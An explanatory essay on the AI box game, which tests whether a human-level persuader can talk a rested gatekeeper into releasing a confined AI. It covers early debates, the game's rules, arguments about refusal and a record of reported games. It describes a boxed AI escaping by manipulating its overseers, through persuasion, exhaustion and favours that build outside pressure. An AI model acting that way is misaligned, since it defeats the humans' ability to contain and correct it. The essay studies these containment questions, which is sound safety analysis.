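# Could a human-level mind persuade a rested, unpressured person to release an AI from a box?

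## The claim and the game devised to test it

Some people believe that no persuader with human-level ability could talk them into releasing a dangerous AI from confinement, provided they were rested, sober and under no threat. The belief comes from a long debate about how to keep advanced AI safe, but it concerns what a conversation can do to someone who has already made up their mind, and whether that person can predict the effect. Since 2002, people have tested versions of it with a role-playing game called the AI box game. One player, the AI player, plays the confined AI and tries to talk the other, the gatekeeper, into letting it out.

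### The parts of the claim

The claim "nobody could talk me into it" can mean different things, depending partly on who is doing the talking. Here, a human-level mind is a person or machine no more persuasive than a very capable human, and a transhuman mind is one far more persuasive than any human. Someone can expect a transhuman mind to persuade them and still doubt that any human could.

The claim is also in the first person. "Nobody could persuade me" is a much weaker statement than "nobody could persuade anyone". If a single gatekeeper gives in, the general statement is false, but everyone else's claim about themselves could still be true. Each of them would then need to explain why they differ from the person who gave in.

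The gatekeeper must also be rested, sober and under no threat ("unimpaired" for short), which rules out cases where the persuader mostly exploits exhaustion, drink or fear. Someone must fix the criteria for being unimpaired before the conversation starts. Otherwise a gatekeeper who gave in can always say afterwards that he had slept badly, and the claim can never be shown to be false.

People who make the claim rarely give a time limit, which matters because resisting for two hours is different from resisting through months of daily conversation. A gatekeeper who starts rested will also not be rested twelve hours later, so a very long session no longer meets the claim's own conditions.

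Last, release has to mean a knowing, voluntary decision to let the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, because that is a failure of attention. The gatekeeper does not have to agree with the AI, so letting it out because he is sick of arguing still counts as release. If he refuses, he has held out, even if he finds the AI's case convincing.

### Why anyone proposed a box

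Boxing an AI means running it on isolated hardware, connected to the outside only through a narrow channel, such as a text terminal, to the people in charge. If a system may turn out much more capable than its makers, and they cannot be sure its goals are good, confinement looks like a way to study or question it before trusting it. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) examined "oracles", confined AIs that can only answer questions. He judged them strictly safer than unconfined AIs but still not particularly safe, partly because the people questioning them can be manipulated or may come to depend on them.

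That worry is at least as old as December 1998, when Brian Atkins wrote to a mailing list that it seemed far-fetched that an AI would break out no matter what its keepers did. Another subscriber, Billy Brown, answered with six reasons to think it would. Three concerned software and its flaws, and three concerned people. The AI might persuade or bribe someone to let it out, argue in court that it was a person held as a slave, or win over the press. Brown added that he had thought of all this in only fifteen minutes, and he was only human. In *Re: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)*, Atkins (1998) replied with the example of a company that keeps its AI in a locked room with no network connection and sets very strict rules for the staff who deal with it. He thought that ought to hold, barring some television plot device. The claim about an unpersuadable gatekeeper concerns only one item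 on Brown's list, the possibility that the AI persuades a guard to release it.

The question came back in June 2001 in a form closer to the later game. On SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and other far-reaching technology, Jimmy Wales and Carl Feynman argued in a thread headed "Effective(?) AI Jail". Wales imagined a boxed superintelligence whose designer had done his best to make it "Friendly", the list's word for an AI that is safe and good for humanity, without anyone knowing whether he had succeeded. Wales would go in and talk to it for thirty minutes, armed, and without a key to the box. Feynman replied on 15 June that keeping an AI in forever is easy. What makes a jail useful is that somebody can open it, and then somebody has to decide when. (He went on to describe how pressure for release might build up outside the box, with no trickery at all.)

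Wales's missing key is a sensible precaution, because a visitor without it cannot open the box, however the conversation goes. But it only moves the decision to whoever holds the key, and that person will have to learn about the AI somehow. In the game that followed a year later, the person who talked to the AI also held the key.

### Yudkowsky's game

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had heard the case for boxing many times. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to SL4 of 6 July, Yudkowsky (2002) set out the usual argument as a dialogue. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers. The other objects that a transhuman AI would simply convince them to let it out. The first replies, "No matter what it says, I can always just say no." The second then proposes an experiment in which they meet in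 a private chat channel for at least two hours. The first speaker may resolve in advance to believe whatever he likes, as strongly as he likes, and he collects $10 if he has not let the AI out by the end.

By the time of that message, Yudkowsky had already played the AI in the two games that made the experiment famous, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, and had persuaded both to let him out. He wrote the protocol afterwards, based on those games, and regretted not having specified it earlier.

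The rules require the gatekeeper to keep talking for the whole session, which is held in text and lasts at least two hours. He may resist however he likes, with good arguments, bad arguments or flat refusal, or even by dropping out of character, but he may not walk away. One forum reader, whom Yudkowsky later quoted, didn't see why resisting would be hard, since he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. The requirement to engage is meant to rule this out, because a guard who never takes in what the AI says may provide excellent security, but his success doesn't show whether he can resist persuasion.

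The rules forbid real bribes and threats. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper money or send anyone to frighten him, and the only material stake is the sum that the AI player pays a gatekeeper who holds out. Within the fiction, the AI can promise or threaten anything. Onlookers often guessed that Yudkowsky had won this way, by threatening to destroy the world or offering a trillion dollars. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) thought such tactics would fairly obviously fail, because the gatekeeper would keep saying no. The rules matter to the claim because they exclude coercion of the player, which could actually make someone give in against their will.

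The rules on what counts as release are strict and favour the gatekeeper. If he accepts a gift in the role-play that a real AI could use to escape, the AI player still hasn't won, because the gatekeeper must deliberately decide to let the AI go. There is also only one gatekeeper. Yudkowsky conceded in the protocol that, where security is lax, a real AI might escape through "a night janitor with a cellphone", but the test excludes that route unless the players agree otherwise beforehand. The gatekeeper may make the AI answer "advice" from imaginary friends, but he may not consult real friends or make the AI argue before a simulated committee.

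One convention helps the AI player. If the gatekeeper runs a test within the story or inspects the AI's source code, the AI player supplies the result. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay pointed out that the AI player might produce documents and mathematical proofs of good intent that the gatekeeper has to accept as genuine, and he thought these could persuade him to open the box. A release won this way would show that strong evidence of safety can persuade a person, but it would be much weaker evidence that talk alone could persuade the same person.

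### Cheating, commitment and secrecy

Most of the doubts that people still raise about the game appeared within three days in replies to the announcement, under the heading *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. Michael Wiik called the protocol ridiculous because the person playing the AI could lie, beginning with the promise to follow the rules. Yudkowsky replied on 7 July 2002 that the gatekeeper makes the final decision about what breaks the protocol, and that the AI wins only when the gatekeeper sends an email saying that he let it out. An AI player therefore can't win by cheating without the gatekeeper's consent, and Yudkowsky argued that getting that consent "shows something in itself". This is a good answer to the charge that the AI player could cheat to win, but it doesn't address the possibility that both players want the same result.

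Hal Finney, writing on 8 July 2002, asked about the gatekeepers' motives. He was impressed that apparently firm people had changed their minds in two hours, but he wondered how committed they had been. They had said they were determined to keep the AI in, and he wanted to know why, and what they imagined would happen if they let it out. He suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, and even give him reasons to refuse, so that readers could judge his resolve. His point has force because the gatekeeper has little real reason to refuse. A $10 payment gives him one that holds whatever happens in the story, but it is small, and the catastrophe a real guard would fear is imaginary.

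Anders Sandberg had proposed addressing this problem with a richer scenario played out by a group, perhaps with a committee as gatekeeper. Yudkowsky, also on 8 July, welcomed the idea but wanted people to report such sessions as role-playing. A role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance of winning, but he wrote that it would have been perfectly fair for the experiment to show that the AI's side had no chance.

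By default, the players reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky explained on 9 July that he did not want people to read the transcript and decide that *that* would not have convinced them. Readers who do not know what happened to the gatekeeper will find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. Secrecy is a sensible way to unsettle overconfident people, and it guards against a real error, since the failure of one line of argument is little evidence that the next will fail. But it also weakens the game as evidence. Outsiders have only the two players' word for the result, and they cannot check whether the gatekeeper was trying, whether he understood the rules, or whether he gave in to an argument, to tiredness or to the wish to be a good sport.

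### Which claim a release refutes

The protocol was aimed at people who cannot imagine how "even a real transhuman AI" could change their minds once they had made them up. If a human such as Yudkowsky can do it with some people some of the time, a far more able persuader should do at least as well. A commenter under *The hardcore AI box experiment* likewise described the game as a dramatisation of the fact that "even a human" has a fair chance of getting out, but thought it no use for serious analysis beyond that. Yudkowsky hoped it could do more, writing in a message of 7 July that arguments for a bigger box, such as a whole sealed laboratory, become moot once someone clearly demonstrates that humans cannot keep the AI in.

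The narrower claim, that a gatekeeper can resist a human-level mind, can be tested without any such inference. The persuader in the game is human, so a release is a direct counterexample, at least for that gatekeeper and assuming he was unimpaired. A refusal gives a little support to the claim about human-level minds and almost none to the claim about transhuman ones.

The early players did not always keep the two claims apart. In Yudkowsky's 2008 account, the second gatekeeper began by saying that nothing *Yudkowsky* could say would convince him. Yudkowsky asked whether he thought the same of a transhuman AI, and they agreed to a $20 bet only after the man had thought about it and said yes. He therefore entered the game on the stronger claim, but his defeat most plainly contradicts the modest one he started with.

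None of these early statements includes all the conditions in the wording "rested, not drugged, not coerced", which has no identifiable author. The protocol bans real threats, which covers coercion by the AI player, but has no rule about sleep, drink or drugs. The nearest recorded version of the human-level claim is a comment under the 2008 essay. The commenter thought it very probable that a real transhuman AI could convince him, was "quite skeptical" that Yudkowsky could, and offered to bet $2,000 against Yudkowsky's $100. Much later, under *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, one reader could not imagine losing as gatekeeper, and another offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that he would not let the AI out. Neither reader mentioned sleep or sobriety, presumably because they took both for granted.

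Someone who bets at odds of *n* to 1, risking *n* dollars for each dollar he could win, breaks even on average when his chance of losing is 1 in *n* + 1. The $2,000 offer, at 20 to 1, breaks even when that chance is 1 in 21 (about 4.8%), and the $10,000 offer, at 10 to 1, when it is 1 in 11 (about 9.1%).

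## Arguments for and against an unpersuadable gatekeeper

### "I can always just say no"

The simplest argument for the claim does not depend on how good the AI's case is. It runs:

1. At every point in the conversation, the gatekeeper is able to refuse.
2. Refusing takes no skill at debate, because he owes nobody a reason.
3. Before the conversation starts, he adopts the rule of refusing whatever the AI says.
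4. An unimpaired person who has adopted so simple a rule will keep to it.
5. Therefore no human-level mind will talk him into releasing the AI.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, at least in the game, where the protocol lets a gatekeeper rely on "simple refusal to be convinced". The argument depends on step 4. "I can always say no" describes an ability, but people tend to hear it as a prediction and accept step 4 without examining it. A smoker who has decided to quit can decline every cigarette he is offered, yet many such smokers smoke again within the month. The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* had noted beforehand that the rules allowed stubborn refusal, but still released the AI.

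*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* (2023) tries to defend step 4. It argues that a few hours seem a very short time to wear down a commitment when "Just Say No" is a winning strategy, and that prison guards rarely free prisoners who are cleverer than they are. It concludes that the gatekeepers who lost were the wrong people for the job, because they had thought a great deal about strange AI scenarios and were unusually willing to change their minds in response to an argument. Better gatekeepers would be people who hold a simple morality without much reflection, or whose jobs train or select people not to revise their beliefs.

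A commenter objected that a guard who frees a prisoner faces almost certain discovery and a heavy penalty, which give him reasons to refuse that a player in a game lacks. Another replied that someone who released a real AI might also face arrest, although the AI player can remove that danger from the game's story. Even if the essay is right about who makes a good guard, it gives limited support to most people who claim to be unpersuadable. It explains how one person could be unpersuadable when others have given in, but the explanation depends on a settled disposition, which someone who adopted the rule recently may not have.

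### Distrusting a good argument

A gatekeeper who says no to everything can look unreasonable, which the AI can exploit. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) explains why such a refusal can be reasonable. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit a theory of planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks. Many were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, and their theories contradicted one another, so at least some arguments that seemed practically proven had to be false. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should simply believe the professors.

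A convincing argument is little evidence that releasing the AI is safe if the AI would have produced one anyway. To use invented figures, suppose a gatekeeper starts with odds of 1 to 999 that release is safe. Hearing an argument that convinces him should multiply those odds by the chance of hearing one that convincing if release were safe, divided by the chance if it were dangerous. If the AI could produce a convincing argument 90% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. If it could do so 90% of the time when release is safe and 30% of the time when it is dangerous, the odds rise to 3 to 999, or about 0.3%. The ratio would have to be 999 to make the odds even.

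The argument for an unpersuadable gatekeeper is that a skilled persuader's case will sound about as good whether or not release is safe, so how good it sounds is no evidence of safety. The gatekeeper may therefore ignore the case even when he can't find the flaw in it. Alexander still trusts his own reason in most cases, and makes an exception only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. A gatekeeper questioning an AI of unknown loyalty seems to fall well inside that exception.

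Alexander acknowledges that the policy has costs. He thinks people who never learn it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only people who can discover that something basic is wrong. A law student commenting on his essay cited *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The student had found very good arguments for it from virtually everyone involved, while the lone dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. The student also thought Butler was wrong about everything else. Stubbornness helps only when the stubborn person is right. A gatekeeper who refuses will usually be right, because he can reconsider a refusal tomorrow but can't take back a release.

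More importantly for the present question, the policy justifies refusing but doesn't show that anyone will refuse. Alexander says he would nod, agree that an argument makes complete sense, and decline to change his mind, which is what a successful gatekeeper must do. But his own story is about a man whom books repeatedly convinced, by argument alone, before he learned to distrust them. Someone who has learned to discount clever reasoning may be no better protected against pity or boredom.

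### The limits of imagination

Many people who say they could not be persuaded to release the AI argue that they cannot imagine what would persuade them. This assumes that they would have thought of a persuasive argument if one existed. Yudkowsky answered in his 2008 essay that failing to think of one shows only that they have not found it yet. When people asked how he had won his games, he refused to tell them and advised them to "respect the unknown unknowns".

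The objection is right about the second step. A gatekeeper who tries to imagine being persuaded does so alone, for a few minutes, in a calm mood, and tends to treat each argument as a single remark to which he would obviously answer no. The persuader has hours, sees every reply, and can drop arguments that aren't working. Imagining how he will feel at the end of such an exchange is much harder for the gatekeeper than imagining himself rejecting its last sentence.

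Still, when people fail to imagine an argument that would persuade them, that is some evidence that none exists. The evidence is stronger the more likely they were to think of such an argument if there were one. Most people can't imagine what would talk them into poisoning their own children, and nearly all of them are surely right that nothing would. Adults have also spent their lives being begged, flattered, argued with and sold to by other humans, so they have a fair sample of what a human-level persuader can do, but none of what a transhuman one can do. The objection therefore weakens confidence about transhuman minds much more than confidence about human ones.

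It also does not apply to a gatekeeper who relies on a rule. He claims only that he would refuse every argument, including those he has not thought of. To rebut that claim, an opponent has to explain why the gatekeeper would stop following the rule.

### Changing what the gatekeeper wants

Yudkowsky opens the protocol with an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker says he does not see how an AI could make him let it out if he did not want to. The other replies, "It would make you want to let it out." This is the best reply to the "always say no" argument. Nothing outside the gatekeeper enforces his rule, so he has to choose it again with each message, and he will do so only while he wants to keep it more than he wants anything that breaking it would bring. Conversation can change what people want, so the AI could succeed by getting him to give up the rule.

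The argument is valid, but it establishes only a possibility. A post on the web forum LessWrong, *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), unintentionally shows how little follows from that. Under the protocol, if the AI player says that he is handing over a cure for cancer, both players treat the cure as real. The post's author reasoned that the AI player could therefore win in seconds by announcing a text designed to fire exactly the right neurons to convince the gatekeeper, and asked, "But what have we learnt?" A commenter, Oscar Cunningham, answered that the AI should supply only what both players agree it could supply, and that since the gatekeeper doubts that anyone could take over his mind, the AI player has to actually convince him. The argument about wants has the same limit. A mind that could make a gatekeeper want to release it would get out, but the dispute is about whether any human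 can do this to a particular rested person in an evening.

A gatekeeper can also decide beforehand to treat any desire to drop the rule as a sign that someone is manipulating him. He could drop this second rule too, but the persuader would have to talk him out of both rules in the same few hours.

The gatekeeper may be safer still if he wants little that the AI can offer. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* treats the magic Ring in Tolkien's novel as a hostile AI that fits its temptations to whoever carries it. The Ring offers Sam, a gardener, the power to turn a whole wasteland into a garden, and he refuses partly because he wants only a small garden, which he can have without it. A novel is not evidence about real people, but an AI does have less leverage over someone who wants little from it. In the game, the AI player isn't allowed to offer anything real, so he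 has to rely on the gatekeeper's own motives, such as curiosity, sympathy, a wish to be fair, or a wish to end the session.

Good reasons for the rule may not help a gatekeeper keep it. One who refuses because he cannot check the AI's promises, or because release is irreversible, has a stronger case than one who is merely obstinate, but he also gives the AI much more to argue against. It can question whether delay is harmless, or propose a way to check its promises.

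### A box that someone must be able to open

Carl Feynman argued that somebody must be able to open any jail, and he supported this with a story about how an AI might get out even when everyone is suspicious. The first visitor to the boxed superintelligence comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire. The second gets advice that saves her marriage. Others bring back a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (an unsolved problem in mathematics), spiritual insights that start a mass movement, and the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI never asks to leave. Then the billionaire offers five billion dollars to have it run a mutual fund, the wife wants it to counsel other couples, the mathematician wants to correspond with it, the pharmacologist asks for a laboratory for the AI, and the guru's followers hold a vigil on the owner's lawn. Even if the owner refuses them all, he must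 worry about his board of directors, the government, and a system administrator who has walked off with a backup tape.

Feynman thought mental control of humans was possible, but deliberately left it out of the story to make his case stronger. Applied to the gatekeeper, the argument is that nobody has reason to keep an AI in a box that nobody will ever open. A gatekeeper who might open it must be willing to act on some reasons, and a capable AI can supply those reasons or a good imitation of them. So the AI might persuade any gatekeeper worth having.

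The first premise is too strong. In another early mailing-list exchange, a subscriber who signed himself Dan wrote that an AI with no way to communicate is just "a giant space heater", and that its owners might as well shut it down. That is true of a silent AI, but an oracle that answers questions from inside its box can be useful for years without leaving it. (Dan also doubted that a liberal democracy could keep an AI locked up while it constantly begged for a little access, which is closer to Feynman's worry.)

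The gatekeeper can also refuse to be persuaded by the AI while still accepting evidence from others. He might agree to release it if outside inspectors certify it as safe, and otherwise resolve to disregard everything said in the conversation. This keeps the box useful and the rule intact, but the inspectors must then judge whether the AI is safe, and they need a source of evidence for that. The option barely exists in the game, because the AI player decides the result of any test.

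Feynman's story is a serious objection to relying on boxes. It is a much weaker objection to the claim about a single conversation, because the visitors are other people, their gifts are real, and a human-level mind couldn't provide most of those gifts. Even if a gatekeeper is right that nobody will ever persuade him, the board could still vote to release the AI.

### Blaming every release on impairment

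If a gatekeeper who seems rested and sober releases the AI, someone who believes that such a person cannot be persuaded could argue that the release itself proves he was more tired or upset than he looked. If they say this about every release, their claim becomes untestable, because refusing to release the AI has become part of the definition of "unimpaired".

Criteria fixed in advance prevent anyone from deciding after the test that the gatekeeper was impaired. A witness could record how long he slept, a breath-test reading, any medication, and his statement that nobody has threatened him. If the record meets thresholds that both sides have agreed on, he counts as unimpaired for the test, even if he later says he felt foggy. The thresholds will sometimes pass a person who is in poor shape, so a defender may occasionally lose unfairly. He can reduce that risk by asking for stricter thresholds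 before the first message.

There are other excuses for a loss besides tiredness. Under *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the reader who offered to bet at 10 to 1 speculated that losing gatekeepers do not take the experiment seriously enough, or even want the AI to get out so that people will worry more about AI safety. Either could well be true, but a defender who raises them only after a release makes the claim untestable again, so both sides also need to agree in advance on how to check for them. Another commenter there suggested that a trusted third party read the log and publish only a few facts, such as whether the AI player offered a bribe or whether the gatekeeper gave in to spread the word about AI safety. With both players' consent, this would allow an outside check without publishing an embarrassing conversation.

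Other doubters question whether the games happened as reported. One wrote in *About the AI-Box experiment* that nothing could rationally convince him of what had happened in a game until he saw the chat. A commenter replied that even a log might be fake, and that it was unclear what would convince a sufficiently sceptical reader, short of running the experiment in front of him. That standard is demanding but possible to meet, whereas no demonstration can satisfy someone who treats any release as a sign that something was wrong with the gatekeeper.

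### When the conversation does the impairing

A gatekeeper who fixes his criteria at the start may not keep to them later. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay argued that people puzzled by his wins are wrong to look for an argument clever enough to convince them as they sit calmly reading. The commenter suspected that Yudkowsky won largely by pushing the gatekeeper so far out of his comfort zone that he no longer thought clearly, and added that two hours is a long time. After that, the argument only had to be good enough to save face. This was a guess by someone who had not seen the games and who later withdrew endorsement of it. But it fits the one detail that the gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* volunteered, that the session was exhausting.

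If the guess is right, "unimpaired" could mean unimpaired when the conversation starts or unimpaired at the moment of decision. The second reading makes the claim easier to defend but weaker, because discomfort, pressure to answer and the wish to be finished are ordinary parts of persuasion. A defender who excludes them all is claiming only that he could resist a persuader who had no effect on him. The first reading is closer to what people seem to mean when they say that nobody could talk them into it. If the session lasts no more than two or three hours, most of the strain on a rested person will come from the conversation, so a release fairly counts against him.

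To tell whether a gatekeeper was persuaded or just worn out, a tester could make him sleep on his decision and confirm it the next morning. If he still wants to open the box after a night's rest, he has changed his mind, but if he is horrified at what he did, he had probably just worn out. The game has no such check. Its protocol lets the AI player respond to a gatekeeper who asks for a week to think by announcing that the week has passed and carrying on talking, so the person playing the gatekeeper gets no rest.

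It is also odd to require that the gatekeeper be rested and sober if refusing takes no skill, since a half-asleep person can type "no". Adding those conditions seems to concede that following the rule takes some mental effort, though probably much less than judging an argument. The gatekeeper has to remember that he made the rule and tolerate some discomfort to keep it, but he doesn't have to find a flaw in the AI's reasoning. Tiredness could make him less likely to release the AI, because its reasoning becomes too much trouble to follow, or more likely, because he wants the conversation to end. The experiments on fatigue and distraction bear on which effect is larger.

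In *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, an AI player describes eventually conceding to a gatekeeper who kept flatly refusing. The AI player had threatened to send extremely unpleasant text unless the gatekeeper gave in. The gatekeeper answered "Acknowledged." and later declined even to name something he would find disgusting. But the threat was a bluff with almost nothing prepared behind it, so the game barely tested the gatekeeper's habit of refusing.

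## The games people have played

Players have reported the outcomes of at least sixteen AI box games, with eight releases and eight refusals. The players chose one another, and some outcomes are more likely to become public than others, so the even split doesn't mean a gatekeeper has a 50% chance of giving in. Still, the games are the closest thing to a direct test of the claim.

Two people between them played the AI in eleven of the sixteen games. Yudkowsky listed his first two, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, with what he would have owed each man for keeping the AI in the box. He later wrote that people had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and that he played three more games after making sure they could afford to lose the money. He won the first of these, lost the next two, and then stopped because he disliked the person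 he became when he started to lose.

The other is a LessWrong user who lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported two games from that September, one that he won as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage lost two more as the AI the same month, and by the end of the year he gave his record as three wins and three losses. (That record appears to cover only his games as the AI. If it includes his win as gatekeeper, the table below has one release too many.)

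Five other people played the AI once each. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes the only release in the table that has a published transcript. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* and *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection* are accounts by AI players who failed. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper, Datawitch, describes releasing an AI played by Ra. A dash in the table marks a missing detail.

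| Date | AI player and gatekeeper | Stake | Length | Outcome | Transcript | Gatekeeper's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky and Nathan Russell | $10 to the gatekeeper for refusing | – | Release | Private | – |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky and David McFadzean | $20 to the gatekeeper for refusing | About 4 h | Release | Private | – |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky and an unnamed gatekeeper | Larger | – | Release | Private | Says he was indifferent to the stake |
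| By 2008 | Yudkowsky and others (two games) | Larger | – | Two refusals | Private | – |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage and Leotal | – | About 6 h | Refusal | Private | Found it emotionally wrecking |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider and Tuxedage | – | 1 h 20 min | Refusal; AI player conceded | Private | Had not prepared |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage and SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 if released | – | Release | Private; outsider read it | Talked at length with the AI player afterwards |
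| September 2013 | Tuxedage and Alexei | $300 to play, $750 if released | 2 h 30 min | Refusal | Private | Came close to giving in |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage and an anonymous gatekeeper | Same | 5 h | Refusal | Private; outsider read it | Came close to giving in |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage and others (two games) | – | – | Two releases | Private | – |
| 2015 | pinkgothic and Tarwedge | None | 2 h 32 min | Release | Published, partly from memory | Confused near the end |
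| 2024 | Ra and Datawitch | None | About 4 h | Release | Private | Nervous before, exhausted after |
| Undated | Unnamed AI player and anonymous gatekeeper | – | 2 h 20 min | Refusal | – | Found it uninteresting |
| Undated | Double and DaemonicSigil | None | – | Refusal; AI player conceded | –; a witness watched | – |

Nobody seems to have recorded how long any gatekeeper had slept, or whether he had been drinking or taking medication. Nothing suggests that any of them was impaired when play began, but the claim requires a check on the gatekeeper's condition, and none of the games included one.

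Some other accounts are too uncertain to count. A commenter under Tuxedage's September post recalled a series of games in which every gatekeeper let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian, who refused to discuss the matter past a certain point. The commenter called this memory "extremely fallible". Under pinkgothic's post, a reader said the AI had won another published game, but someone who had apparently played the AI in that game replied that it hadn't.

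People have also started to re-create the game with language models. In one version, Anthropic's model Claude plays a superintelligence trying to talk its way out of the box. The instructions address the players together and promise to label the output a simulation. If a model also plays the gatekeeper, the outcome is not evidence of whether a person would give in.

### The gatekeeper who said zero

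pinkgothic and Tarwedge had role-played together in text for years before their game in 2015. Beforehand, pinkgothic asked Tarwedge how likely the AI was to win. He answered 0%, "considering my stated goal is to keep you in the box by any means". He wanted partly to test his own conviction. pinkgothic expected him to win too, and agreed to play mainly because it sounded like fun.

They agreed that the AI would lose if it was still in the box after two and a half hours. Tarwedge planned to stall until time ran out, and for about two hours he set the pace of the conversation. His computer restarted partway through, and he lost his notes and part of the log, which the players rebuilt from memory shortly afterwards. He didn't think to check the clock, and he let the AI out after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes after he had won under the agreed terms.

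Tarwedge very nearly refused, since someone who had glanced at the time would probably have kept the AI in. His decision still refutes his forecast, because he knowingly did the opposite of what he had predicted, without money or threats to push him.

As pinkgothic understood him afterwards, Tarwedge felt that he had run out of arguments for keeping the AI in, or could no longer recall them. He didn't need any, since his rule at the start was to win by any means. He stopped using that rule without being argued out of it, and at some point he seems to have begun treating the game as a debate he could lose.

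The result may not fully apply to a real guard, for two reasons. Alexandra Surdina, who reviewed the session as a neutral third party, was uneasy about the backstory, in which Tarwedge headed a project with competent staff who trusted his judgement. She thought this might have made him more inclined to trust the AI's makers, though probably not by enough to decide the outcome, and she counted the game as a win for the AI. The second reason is that the players role-play as a hobby. A good role-play partner follows the story, and pinkgothic thought Tarwedge was invested enough in his role to find it hard to step outside it. He may therefore have opened the box more readily in character than he would have as himself.

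### Four hours in 2024

Datawitch's belief was close to the claim about human-level minds. Datawitch was already sure that a real superintelligence could get out, but could not imagine losing to "someone of roughly equal capabilities". The outcome seemed so certain that Datawitch at first dismissed Ra's proposal. Datawitch planned to keep refusing even after admitting that the AI was right, dropping out of character if necessary.

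The two lived together, but they played from separate rooms and communicated only by text. They did not bet, because $20 meant nothing to Datawitch, a well-off software engineer, and Ra could not afford a sum that would have mattered. They did not register the game publicly in advance, though Datawitch told a few friends about it. Ra was still confident when they started, which intimidated Datawitch, whose hands were jittering. The game ran for about four hours, and afterwards Datawitch lay slumped over the desk until Ra knocked on the door.

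A commenter asked whether Datawitch had already won when the two hours ran out. Datawitch answered that a gatekeeper can end the game and declare victory at any time after that, but that the AI may continue for as long as it can persuade the gatekeeper to stay. The July 2002 game with McFadzean also ran past two hours, lasting around four by Yudkowsky's account.

So in all three releases with a known length, the gatekeeper gave in after time was up, when he could have left and won. Tuxedage thought he had lost to Alexei because Alexei had to leave as soon as his two and a half hours were over, and he decided to make sure that future gatekeepers had at least four hours free.

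Long sessions don't always end in release. Leotal held out for about six hours and Tuxedage's anonymous opponent for five. But the three timed releases are stronger evidence against someone's claim that no human could ever persuade him to release the AI than against the claim that no human could do it in two hours. They also leave open how much tiredness contributed.

SoundLogic's case comes closest to testing whether a decision to release the AI lasts. Tuxedage persuaded him in September 2013, and when a commenter asked whether he stood by his decision, he replied that after a fair bit of thought he did not. He said it wasn't a spur-of-the-moment lapse, because it had lasted quite a while, and suggested that Tuxedage had induced a "phase" in which he was willing to let the AI out. Datawitch, however, expected to give in again in a rematch, and sooner.

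### Forecasts on both sides

Four gatekeepers gave numerical estimates of their chances before playing. Three of them also estimated how an oracle AI would do against them and against an average person.

| Gatekeeper | Chance that this AI player wins | Oracle AI against me | Oracle AI against an average person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundLogic | 1%, then 10% | 30% | 70% | Release |
| Alexei | 2% | 99% | – | Refusal |
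| Anonymous | Under 1% | 50% | 80% | Refusal |
| Tarwedge | 0% | 25% | 80% | Release |

SoundLogic raised his figure to 10% after hearing about Tuxedage's earlier games. If the first three forecasts were right, there was about a 13% chance of at least one release among those games, so one release is only weak evidence against them. Tarwedge's forecast of zero was wrong because it ruled out what happened.

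All three gatekeepers who gave both of the last two estimates thought an average person would be much easier to persuade than themselves. They may have been right, since people who volunteer as gatekeepers could well be more stubborn than most. But two of the three released the AI when a human played it, and afterwards all three greatly raised their estimates of an oracle AI's chances against them. SoundLogic's estimate rose from 30% to at least 99%.

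Alexei, who held out, had thought he couldn't lose because he couldn't imagine an argument that would move him. He came away thinking this was a terrible way to estimate the chance. He said he nearly lost a couple of times and would have lost under the original rules, which let the AI player decide the facts of the story. At his request, the players had given that power to the gatekeeper instead. The anonymous gatekeeper had thought that winning would be trivial for anyone who didn't take the conversation seriously. That approach worked until, well into the game, he found he had to think about what Tuxedage was saying.

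The AI players were no better at forecasting. Tuxedage gave himself a 90% chance of beating Alexei and an 85% chance of beating the anonymous gatekeeper, but lost both games, while pinkgothic expected to lose and won.

Gatekeepers' estimates after a game also call for caution. Alexei put Tuxedage's chance against an average person at 80%, and the anonymous gatekeeper put it at 90%, although both had just beaten him. Tuxedage wondered whether he had won through luck and impressed his opponents only because they had paid to play. People who have spent $300 on a game like to believe it was remarkable.

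### Who plays, and for what

Gatekeepers are volunteers, and their usual motive is curiosity. SoundLogic played because he could not imagine what kind of argument might work on him and considered this a gap in his knowledge. Tuxedage chose Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper by taking the highest bids. A person who pays to find out how he might be persuaded has a reason to listen that a guard on duty lacks. Other volunteers played to prove that they could not lose, so they may have been more determined than most people. It is hard to say which motive affects the results more.

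Far fewer people want to play the AI than the gatekeeper, according to one commenter. Those who play the AI repeatedly become good at it. Tuxedage researched SoundLogic's opinions and personality before their game and prepared thirty to forty approaches. Games with such practised, prepared players are a fair test of the claim, but a poor guide to what an average talker could achieve.

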